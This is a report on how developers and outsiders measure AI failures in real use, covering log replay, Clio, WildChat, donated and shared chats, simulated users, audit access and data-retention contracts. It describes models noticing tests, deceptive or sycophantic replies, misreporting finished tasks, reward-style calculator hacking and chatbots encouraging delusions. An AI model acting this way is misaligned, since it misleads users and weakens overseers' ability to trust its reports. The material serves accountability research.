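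Even an accurate rate applies only to the period in which it was measured. In the typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it did from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' hidden instructions in those months.

### Whether the model could tell

Replaying real conversations largely solves the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 whole conversations and asked whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. It classed 5.4 percent of the real conversations and 5.1 percent of the simulated ones as evaluations. It classed 98.9 to 100 percent of those from conventional evaluations correctly, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

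The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's raw reasoning for explicit references to being in an alignment test. They found them in 0.018 percent of real conversations, compared with 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs in two groups of alignment evaluations. In simulated conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

These measurements and the grades for dishonesty both depend on reasoning that a monitor can read. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so the method may not work as well on newer models.

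### The traffic left out

The study covered only ChatGPT's Thinking models. The researchers excluded business, API and temporary-chat traffic, employees' chats, and everything from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Coding agents need a different kind of simulation. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees and asked a judge model to identify the real run in each pair of one real and one simulated run.

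At first, the simulated run fooled the judge only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what it would be if the judge were guessing. Few outsiders could attempt this, because it requires the customer's code as well as the transcript.

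### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

Eight months before the simulation study, OpenAI had used its logs to count users in three overlapping groups who showed signs of trouble. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

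The percentages are small, but ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users. Windows Central calculated in *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* that the psychosis figure comes to about 560,000 people a week. The same calculation gives about 1.2 million people a week for the suicide figure.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each problem, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and used an automated system to search for such conversations. It warned that the estimates might change materially as the methods improved. As in screening for a rare disease, false alarms can outnumber real cases even when the detector is rarely wrong. OpenAI put possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 0.01 percent of messages, or 100 in a million. If that is the true number, a detector that finds 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the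 other messages would flag about 1,090 in total, of which about 1,000 would be false alarms.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives, but did not say in the post how many there were or how it allowed for them. Outsiders can examine little beyond the general definitions. Even readers with the transcripts would face some disagreement, since clinicians judging whether the model's replies in such conversations were acceptable agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

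These figures also measure users, not the model. OpenAI did not publish how often ChatGPT answered such people badly in ordinary traffic, only estimates of how much an update to GPT-5 had improved its replies. It estimated that the update had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 percent in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 percent in those about emotional reliance. It also reported that the updated model gave acceptable answers in 91 percent of a set of difficult suicide and self-harm conversations, up from 77 percent, but cautioned that such error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Outsiders therefore could not work out how many people had received a bad answer before or after the update.

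Williams and colleagues later reported an absolute rate for a similar measure, finding that GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies in March 2026. This rate and the October estimate of 10 messages per 100,000 with signs of psychosis or mania do not show that the model fails such users half the time, because they come from different models, months, users and definitions. OpenAI could calculate the actual failure rate from its logs, but outsiders cannot calculate it from these two figures.

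### Sorting conversations without reading them

Anthropic's researchers built Clio, a tool for studying Claude conversations that employees are generally not allowed to read (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Software groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The tool discards groups with too few people or conversations, and analysts see only the summaries and the counts. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

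The first study covered a million conversations from Claude's free and individual paid plans and found that coding was the most common use. The safety team's version omits some of the privacy filters and can trace results back to accounts. It uncovered a network of automated accounts producing keywords for search-engine spam. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, so a reviewer checking transcripts one at a time would have passed them all.

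Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its own safeguards. The company's misuse classifiers had been flagging people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who discussed a monster's combat statistics. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An outsider with only a count of blocked or flagged messages could not have found either problem.

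Tamkin and colleagues say that the tool can miss harmful behaviour, so finding none does not prove that there is none. They also say that it is no use for a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations, and that the published results exclude all business customers.

### The disempowerment study

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses Clio to measure a failure called *disempowerment*, in which an AI model leaves someone holding false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each. The potential for false beliefs, or "reality distortion", counts as severe if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.

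Researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic gives the corresponding figures as 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

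Some transcripts showed that users had gone on to act. For example, some had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say they regretted it. The researchers found signs of such "actualized" distortion in users' actions in 0.018 percent of conversations and in their beliefs in 0.048 percent. These figures are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

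The rates of severe cases depend heavily on the grader. In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one step of the human's, but this measure counts a "severe" rating as agreement even when the human chose "moderate." For reality distortion, moderate cases were about five times as common as severe ones. If Opus rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, more than half of the cases it labeled "severe" would be moderate.

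The category for users who treat Claude as an authority over them wrongly included many who had ordered Claude to call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues say their results should not be read as high-precision estimates.

The researchers also looked for a trend, but Anthropic's own records did not go back far enough because the company deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time. They instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed. As with the GPT-4o update, users tended to like what might be bad for them, giving conversations with disempowerment potential more approval than average.

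Sharma and colleagues published their full definitions and the instructions for the grader. Outsiders can therefore dispute the definitions, try the grader on other conversations, or ask another developer to run it on its own traffic. But only Anthropic can repeat the measurement on the original sample.

### Outside questions, inside data

In 2026 Anthropic let outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each design a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations, which Anthropic ran through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) explained that, for outside researchers, the analyses developers publish "often answer the lab's questions, rather than their own". The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations in its sample involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo, whereas earlier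 research had suggested that people mostly do such work themselves.

The researchers received group summaries and counts but never saw a conversation. They were free to publish unflattering findings, and Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the groups in each study, mostly where they described ways around its safeguards. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results. Anthropic gave reasons for its redactions but made the final decision on what to share.

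Without transcripts, the outside teams found errors hard to catch. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however trivial, and the results will make the service look worse than it is. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks. The outside teams instead practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. The researchers gained real independence by being allowed to ask the questions, but they still had to trust the answers.

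### Forecasts as a form of accountability

Williams and colleagues argue that published forecasts would make developers easier to hold to account. Before a release, a developer would state how often it expected each failure to occur. A good score on a test set doesn't commit it to any such prediction. After the release, the developer would report how often users had encountered each failure, and outsiders could see how well it understood its own model. A company that forecast 2 failures per 100,000 and then reported 35 would need to explain the difference.

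The GPT-5.4 study is a reasonably good argument for the idea, because much of what the researchers reported was unwelcome. After seeing the outcomes, they found they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The mistake had made the simulation look better, and they corrected it. They also published the rates for all twenty categories. Outsiders can use these to recalculate the comparisons and can compare the successive forecasts in the registry, but they have to take OpenAI's word for the real rates.

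A forecast that matches the measured failure rate does not show that the grader is accurate, because the same grader scores both the simulated replies and the real ones. If it misses half of all failures, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate, and they will still match. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but outsiders would need the transcripts to check them on this traffic.

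The developer also chooses which failures to forecast. The twenty categories do not include sycophancy, the reason for the GPT-4o rollback, although those for delusions and emotional reliance cover some of its effects. They also omit bad medical advice, so if ChatGPT told someone with a blood clot to rest the leg, that answer might not count as a failure in the study.

Outside researchers have complained that companies release only the data they want people to see, Guo reported in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," said Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who helps lead a project that collects real AI conversations for public use. Williams and colleagues also tried their method on public conversations, and the errors were larger.

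## How well outsiders can estimate failures without the logs

Those public conversations came from WildChat. In April 2023, researchers at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users did not need an account, but they had to agree that the researchers could publish their conversations. The first release has about a million conversations from the chatbots' first year, and a later version has 4.8 million and runs to July 2025.

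An outsider can replay WildChat's conversations with a current model and count the failures, much as OpenAI does with its private records. The resulting estimate will be close to the model's real failure rate only if those conversations resemble the ones people now have with it. For ChatGPT, only OpenAI can check the estimate against the real rate.

### OpenAI's test of WildChat

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 random WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimated failure rates differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers replayed OpenAI's own recent conversations. If a failure occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical estimate from WildChat would be about 4 or 24, and a typical estimate from OpenAI's conversations would be about 6 or 18.

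In a separate analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, two of the researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), added two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and covered 19 kinds of failure. In that analysis, 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). An outsider who estimated 10 failures per 100,000 could therefore be fairly confident only that the true number was between about 1 and 110. Some of the average errors are larger than the paper's, and Sheahan and Carroll say the extra models may explain such differences.

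Estimates this rough can still separate common failures from rare ones, because the rates span four orders of magnitude. They are much less useful for comparing one model with the next. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The WildChat data did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the behaviour was new with that model.

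For at least one release, outsiders who knew an earlier model's real failure rates could have made better estimates by assuming the rates had not changed than by using WildChat. The rates OpenAI has published for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differ by an average factor of about 1.8 across the twenty categories, compared with WildChat's usual error of 2.44. (The 1.8 is a geometric mean, which Williams and colleagues apparently use too.) Published rates go out of date, and they cannot show which failures a new model has made worse. But a developer that published them regularly would probably help outsiders more than a million public conversations do.

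A real outsider's error would probably be even larger than 2.44. OpenAI ran the WildChat conversations through the same safety systems as ChatGPT's live traffic and scored the replies with its own grader. An evaluator who uses the API does not get the ChatGPT app's hidden instructions and filters, and has to write and validate a grader without knowing how OpenAI's would have scored the same replies.

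Outsiders also usually lack the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI tested how much that matters. Its graders use the reasoning only for the misalignment categories, most of which are forms of dishonesty. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning, the average error in those categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0. With the paper's three models it rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts. OpenAI defines fabricating facts as presenting information as true after indicating in the reasoning that it is not. A grader without the reasoning cannot apply that definition, so even an accurate estimate in that category may be a coincidence.

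### Where the test breaks down

Estimates based on WildChat were least accurate for failures that arise when a model works as an agent. Sheahan and Carroll mark six of their eight misalignment categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished tasks, as the most relevant to such work. They report that estimation errors were about 37 times larger in these six than in the other categories.

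That number is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6, because that average covers the same six categories and only two others. Even if the estimates for the other two were perfect, the six would be off by an average factor of at most about 5.5. Sheahan and Carroll do not explain the discrepancy. A few very large errors could produce it if they used a different kind of average for each figure. The direction of the result is still plausible, because WildChat has little tool use and about 67 percent of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages.

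These comparisons all used ChatGPT traffic and left out coding agents and businesses that use the API. An evaluator who estimated the hospital assistant's failure rate from WildChat would not know whether to expect an error of 2 or 20.

Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts failures in other companies' models as well as it does in OpenAI's, because WildChat's users were talking to older ChatGPT models. They have encouraged other developers to run the same check. Even for ChatGPT, the error in estimates based on WildChat will change as people find new uses for the model, so outsiders will need OpenAI to measure it again.

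Sheahan and Carroll also tried WildChat on other companies' models, but had no real failure rates to compare the results with. They sent 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models, although Petri tests for rare and serious misconduct and WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Even a correct ranking of which models fail more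 often doesn't show how often each one fails.

### Who is in WildChat

The Allen Institute for AI warns that its chatbots mainly attracted developers and other people connected to the IT industry. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that more than 200,000 conversations in the larger version came from an automated agent whose owner was apparently taking advantage of the free service. Another large group of conversations followed a recipe, popular in 2023, for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The two groups made up 22 percent of a sample of 27,000 English conversations.

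Researchers can remove traffic that doesn't look like ordinary use, but they have to decide what counts as ordinary. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) dropped 677,000 conversations because their IP addresses appeared to belong to shared networks. Each choice changes the mix of questions and therefore the overall failure rate. OpenAI could say which filtered version is closest to its real traffic, but outsiders have to guess.

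Outsiders can also study WildChat's original replies, as *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) does with 100,000 English conversations. This requires no replay and no access to a model. But the replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results describe models that are several generations old. The study also left out conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, where some of the most serious failures are likely to be.

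### Conversations that users donate

Users can give researchers their conversations without the developer's involvement. ChatGPT lets them export their history, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to the personal data that companies process about them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people for their ChatGPT histories and obtained 138,000 conversations, with 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026.

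These conversations average 6 exchanges, compared with 1.7 in WildChat. Karnam and colleagues recruited heavy users, but that explains only part of the difference, because equally active WildChat users averaged 2.6. People may use a free public chatbot for quick questions and keep longer conversations for their own accounts. WildChat's users also knew that others might read what they typed, while the donors had written most of their messages before anyone asked for them.

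Donated histories can go back further than a developer's own records if the developer deletes old conversations, as Anthropic does. Karnam and colleagues used donated histories to follow the same people for years, and found that the share of conversations in which a user took up a suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent.

An evaluator could also use donated histories to estimate how common each type of question is. Health was the most common topic among the 300 donors, at 10.1 percent. But the donors are quite different from the patients of a hospital that operates on knees. Each donor had to have at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, 61 percent were men, and only four were 65 or older. Other researchers cannot reanalyse the conversations, because Karnam and colleagues promised not to share them and will delete them within three years of finishing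 the project.

Larger and more varied samples are possible. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, recruited through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. But people still have to agree to hand over years of private messages, and most may not. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) began with 2,884 experienced survey-takers who used ChatGPT. Of these, 767 completed the first study and donated their histories, and 425 of those remained after a follow-up that asked for their records of paid survey work. The researchers were studying how often people used ChatGPT to do that work, so anyone who did it constantly had a reason to drop out. The follow-up's consent form did not specifically mention linking the two sets of records, which may have made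 these people less likely to leave.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared people who donated their chats with other users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Of the users surveyed, 237 donated. Donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate. If chatbots are most likely to harm lonely or unhappy users, donated chats will exaggerate the failure rate. Researchers can correct for measured differences, but not for the reasons people withhold particular conversations.

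Donated transcripts often lack the system state, too. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) starts with 553 donated conversations from the companion services Character.AI and Replika, and keeps 145 after removing short ones and pure role-play. The transcripts do not record how users or the companies configured the characters. If a character encourages a user to cut off their family, a researcher cannot tell whether the model did so by default or because someone had instructed it to be possessive.

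### Records from people who were harmed

Researchers can study rare and serious failures by looking for people who have already experienced them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people. The users or their families had reported psychological harm, and the researchers recruited many of them through a support group. A model labelled the messages using 28 definitions, and its labels matched the researchers' labels nearly as well as the researchers' labels matched each other.

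More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2 percent the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in long conversations. WildChat may therefore understate how often chatbots do either, because most of its conversations end after an exchange or two.

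Moore and colleagues recruited people because something had gone wrong, and they excluded histories without evidence of delusions, so none of these percentages is a failure rate for chatbot users in general. The percentages are compatible with OpenAI's far lower rate for reinforcing delusions, which averages over a vast number of ordinary requests. The 19 histories show in detail how a spiral develops, which would help an evaluator write a test for it. But the researchers cannot say whether such spirals affect one user in a thousand or one in a million.

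### Conversations left in public

Chatbot users can also create a public link to a conversation. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, used the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, to find 142,808 such conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. The collection runs to October 2025 and preserves features that WildChat lacks, such as source citations and, for some services, visible reasoning. Most of the conversations (102,740) are from ChatGPT, and only 946 are from Claude.

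OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9 percent of users' messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05 percent in WildChat. Both collections are public, and an evaluator who used ShareChat instead of WildChat would roughly halve the apparent rate of abuse. WildChat's anonymity may have encouraged people to misbehave, while the people who published the conversations in ShareChat usually considered them fit to be seen. Without private records, nobody can tell which figure is closer to ordinary use.

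Users' choice of what to publish probably also makes the chatbots look better. Yan and colleagues used a model to judge whether each service had done what the user wanted. By that measure, Claude fully met 88 percent of users' requests, ChatGPT 83 percent and Perplexity 67 percent. People may share answers because they are useful or impressive, and some share them because they are absurd. The mix could easily differ between services, so the ranking may partly reflect what each service's users like to share.

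Some users did not realise how public the links to their chats were. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reported that anyone could read these conversations on the Internet Archive, and that Google had earlier indexed shared ChatGPT conversations. Such accidents may expose more candid conversations, but researchers then have to decide whether to use messages that users thought almost nobody would see.

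The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations from the archive. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*, the Post found that ChatGPT told people "yes" about ten times as often as "no", and took this as evidence of sycophancy. ChatGPT may be sycophantic, but the ratio alone does not prove it, because an honest model would also say yes most of the time if people mostly asked it to confirm things that are true. Measuring sycophancy would require checking how often the "yes" was wrong.

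### Reports of incidents

Public incident databases collect individual cases of harm, mostly from news reports. For example, the AI Incident Database's report on the exposed ChatGPT conversations says that more than 100,000 were still in the Internet Archive after OpenAI had tried to remove them from Google. The report shows that the problem was real and large, but it does not give the total number of conversations that people had shared, so readers cannot work out how likely a shared conversation was to end up in the archive.

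Incident databases generally have this limitation because they count failures but not how often the model is used. Reports can also increase just because journalists take more interest, and a failure that nobody recognises, such as the missed blood clot, never appears. The reports are more useful for deciding what evaluators should test. For example, a few well-documented cases of bad medical advice would be a good reason to add a category missing from OpenAI's list of twenty.

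### Invented users

Evaluators who lack access to real conversations often have another model play the user. This is cheap and lets them test whole conversations rather than single replies, but in the British trial by Bean and colleagues, results with simulated patients poorly predicted results with real people.

Later studies looked at customer service. In the test suite τ-bench, an AI agent changes flights or handles returns for a simulated customer, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes in a database. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They supplied all their details at the start, rarely seemed unsure what they wanted, and when the agent made a mistake, they changed course instead of complaining.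 The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. Models with higher general ability were not reliably better at imitating customers.

The error was sometimes small. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each group. When GPT-4o played the customer, the rates differed from those for real people by about 10 percentage points on average. Separate groups of real people differed from each other by about 8 points. Some models trained to imitate people were off by about 20 points. An evaluator would not know which simulator to trust without first comparing its results with those from real people.

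*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, and the agent failed in different ways with them than it did with people.

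Outsiders can run these checks themselves, unlike the WildChat test, because they can hire people to talk to the model. But the participants are still playing a part. Someone paid a small fee to pretend to book a flight to Seattle may give up sooner, or stay more polite, than someone who has to be there for a funeral. These studies also measured success rates, where an error of 10 percentage points may be tolerable. If the hospital's assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 20,000 messages, a simulator would need a far smaller error to be useful for estimating that rate.

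### Trading queries, computing power and access

Outsiders who cannot get the logs might ask for more of other resources instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied how far an auditor can substitute one resource for another in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They varied the number of queries, the size of the neural network that the auditor trains to analyse the answers, and how much of the model's internal workings the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the answers. With deeper access, the auditor also sees the model's probabilities and, at a further level, its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations that lead to an answer.

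The table gives their results for three audit tasks. In the fairness task, the numbers are reductions in the average error of the estimate. In the other two, they are gains on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

| Task | More queries | More computing power | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 0.04 to 0.10, with a large enough network | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
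| Detect when a developer has substituted the answer to a different question | No gain with answers alone; otherwise gains up to about 100 queries | Rarely any gain | 0.08 from the model's raw score, about 0.11 more from hidden layers |
| Detect when a language model is lying | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 | 0.13 from the first visible hidden layer, 0.01 or less from each further one |

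In the lie-detection task, which used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, transcripts and access to hidden layers could partly substitute for each other. The detectors scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. For one model, Mistral, more transcripts could fully make up for the missing layers.

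When the developer substituted answers, an auditor who saw only the answers did no better than chance, no matter how many questions they asked or how much computing power they had. The task used small, artificial classifiers that can answer only yes or no, so the result may exaggerate the problem for language models, whose long answers contain many more clues. But it is still a reason for caution about black-box tests of any developer that might want to mislead an auditor, because the auditor has to assume that the answers come from the model that real users get.

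More access does not guarantee a better audit. The lie detectors were trained on models instructed to deceive. With full access and all the transcripts, they scored 0.99 on new lies of the same kind but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge of something dangerous. Adding transcripts often made the detectors slightly worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of lies, perhaps because they had learned quirks of the training examples.

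Goyal and colleagues use "data" to mean queries to the model or, in the lie-detection task, labelled transcripts, rather than records of real use. They mention deployment logs as a resource that others could add to the framework, but did not test them. In the fairness task, they drew the auditor's questions from the same distribution they used to calculate the correct answer, so more queries brought the estimate closer to the truth. The hospital's evaluator has no sample of what patients really ask, so more queries may not make their estimate more accurate.

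## What contracts say about logs, testing and disclosure

The hospital's evaluator needs a sample of patients' actual questions, which the hospital can usually supply without the developer's permission. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer keeps its rights to what it sends and owns what the model returns. Anthropic must treat both as the customer's confidential information, and may share them only with employees, agents and advisers who need them and are bound to keep them confidential. Anthropic will therefore probably refuse an outsider's request for the hospital's transcripts, even if it would like to help. Anthropic's terms allow the hospital to share them itself, though patient privacy law still applies.

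### What developers may do with stored text

Google Cloud keeps the prompts it logs to monitor abuse for up to 90 days, compared with OpenAI's 30. Authorised Google employees may read prompts that its systems flag. The permitted purpose of logging matters more than the retention period. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, as they stood in 2025, Google logged paying customers' prompts and responses "solely for detecting and preventing violations" of its rules on prohibited use, and for disclosures the law requires.

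OpenAI's standard business agreement of May 2025 had a similar clause. It allowed OpenAI to use customers' content to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to improve its products unless the customer agreed. OpenAI has since revised the agreement; ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, lists a version dated 1 December 2025. OpenAI still does not train on API data unless the customer opts in.

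So OpenAI may have the exchange about the swollen calf for a month to look for abuse, but nobody is checking whether the advice was right. Fixing a fault may well count as providing the service, in which case an engineer could investigate an error the hospital reported. That is much narrower than permission to search the hospital's messages for medical mistakes.

The hospital can give the developer more evidence. Anthropic may use any feedback that a customer chooses to send, so a complaint with the exchange attached would give Anthropic the evidence it needs. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also describe a setting that lets Anthropic use a customer's data in its products, including for training, but a hospital is unlikely to turn it on.

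### What zero data retention costs

Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and even then OpenAI keeps some data. It keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Several API features may also store data despite the agreement, including file uploads, batch jobs and OpenAI's evaluation tool. If the hospital tested its assistant with that tool, the test data could stay on OpenAI's servers until someone deleted it.

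OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for a particular model and customer with advance written notice. Under one arrangement, it stores the content encrypted, and no person reads it unless the law requires it. Under another, for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI may keep exchanges that its classifiers flag, and staff may read them. Customers using Anthropic's most capable models agree that it may retain and review their data, which overrides any earlier promise of zero retention.

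Zero retention protects patients because the developer keeps no copy that someone could leak or read. But the developer also loses its best means of noticing that the assistant is failing. In the earlier example, the assistant gave about four dangerous answers a year to late-night medication questions. If 100 similar hospitals used the same model, there would be about 400 a year, which should be enough to reveal the pattern to anyone who could see them together. If all 100 had zero retention, the developer would see none of them, and each hospital would see at most its own four.

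The hospital therefore has to keep its own logs, and keep them long enough to compare them with readmissions. To be useful in an investigation, they should include the patient's message, the reply, any documents the assistant retrieved, the hospital's instructions, the model version and the time. The logs in OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* record changes to users, keys and settings, but not what anyone asked the model, so they can't replace the hospital's own.

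### The dispute over storage in 2026

Developers have argued about storing logs mainly in terms of misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either conversation might look innocent alone. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work.

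For this reason, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required conversations to be stored for 30 days, even for customers who had zero retention for older models. Its staff cannot read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

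Anthropic wrote in a risk report, quoted by Axios, that its data retention requirement could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Competitors did not follow, and OpenAI announced in August that it would keep offering zero retention, with automated checks for misuse. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft was among the companies that restricted their own use of Anthropic's new models. Anthropic offered an alternative to the requirement less than three months after the launch.

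Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the new arrangement, in which customers can store the transcripts in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It alerts the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review anything.

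This arrangement may work well for evaluators, although Anthropic designed it for another purpose. The hospital would control its own store of transcripts and could copy them for an evaluator before they expired. But the software does not check for missed blood clots, and Anthropic's staff would see less than under the original rule.

Until the system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for "their own internal business applications". An assistant that answers patients' questions might not count as internal.

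The company that holds the evidence can change even when a customer keeps using the same model with the same settings. In June 2026, AWS required customers who used Claude Fable 5 through Amazon to let it share their transcripts with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days. By November, AWS was keeping the transcripts itself for up to 30 days, its own staff could review them, and Anthropic received nothing. Anthropic's terms still permit it to retain and review such data, so it could hold the transcripts again.

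Even if a cloud company keeps a copy, the hospital may not be able to use it. AWS, for example, may keep exchanges with some models for safety review even when a customer tells it not to store responses, and the customer cannot retrieve them.

### Hidden reasoning and changes to the model

If the hospital receives any of the model's reasoning, it will probably be a summary. If the summary doesn't mention a blood clot, the hospital can't tell from the summary whether the full reasoning did.

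Trying to extract the full text of a model's reasoning may breach the contract. OpenAI's 2025 agreement banned reverse engineering, including attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services. In September 2024, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had threatened to cut off users who pressed its o1 model to reveal its reasoning. One user who received a warning, the manager of Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, complained that it interfered with his safety testing.

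Customers also have little right to know when a model changes. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI would email them if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", and they then had five business days to give notice that they were leaving. An update that made the model worse at recognising clots might not require an email if every feature still worked. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of most changes to its commercial terms, but those terms don't require similar notice of changes to its models.

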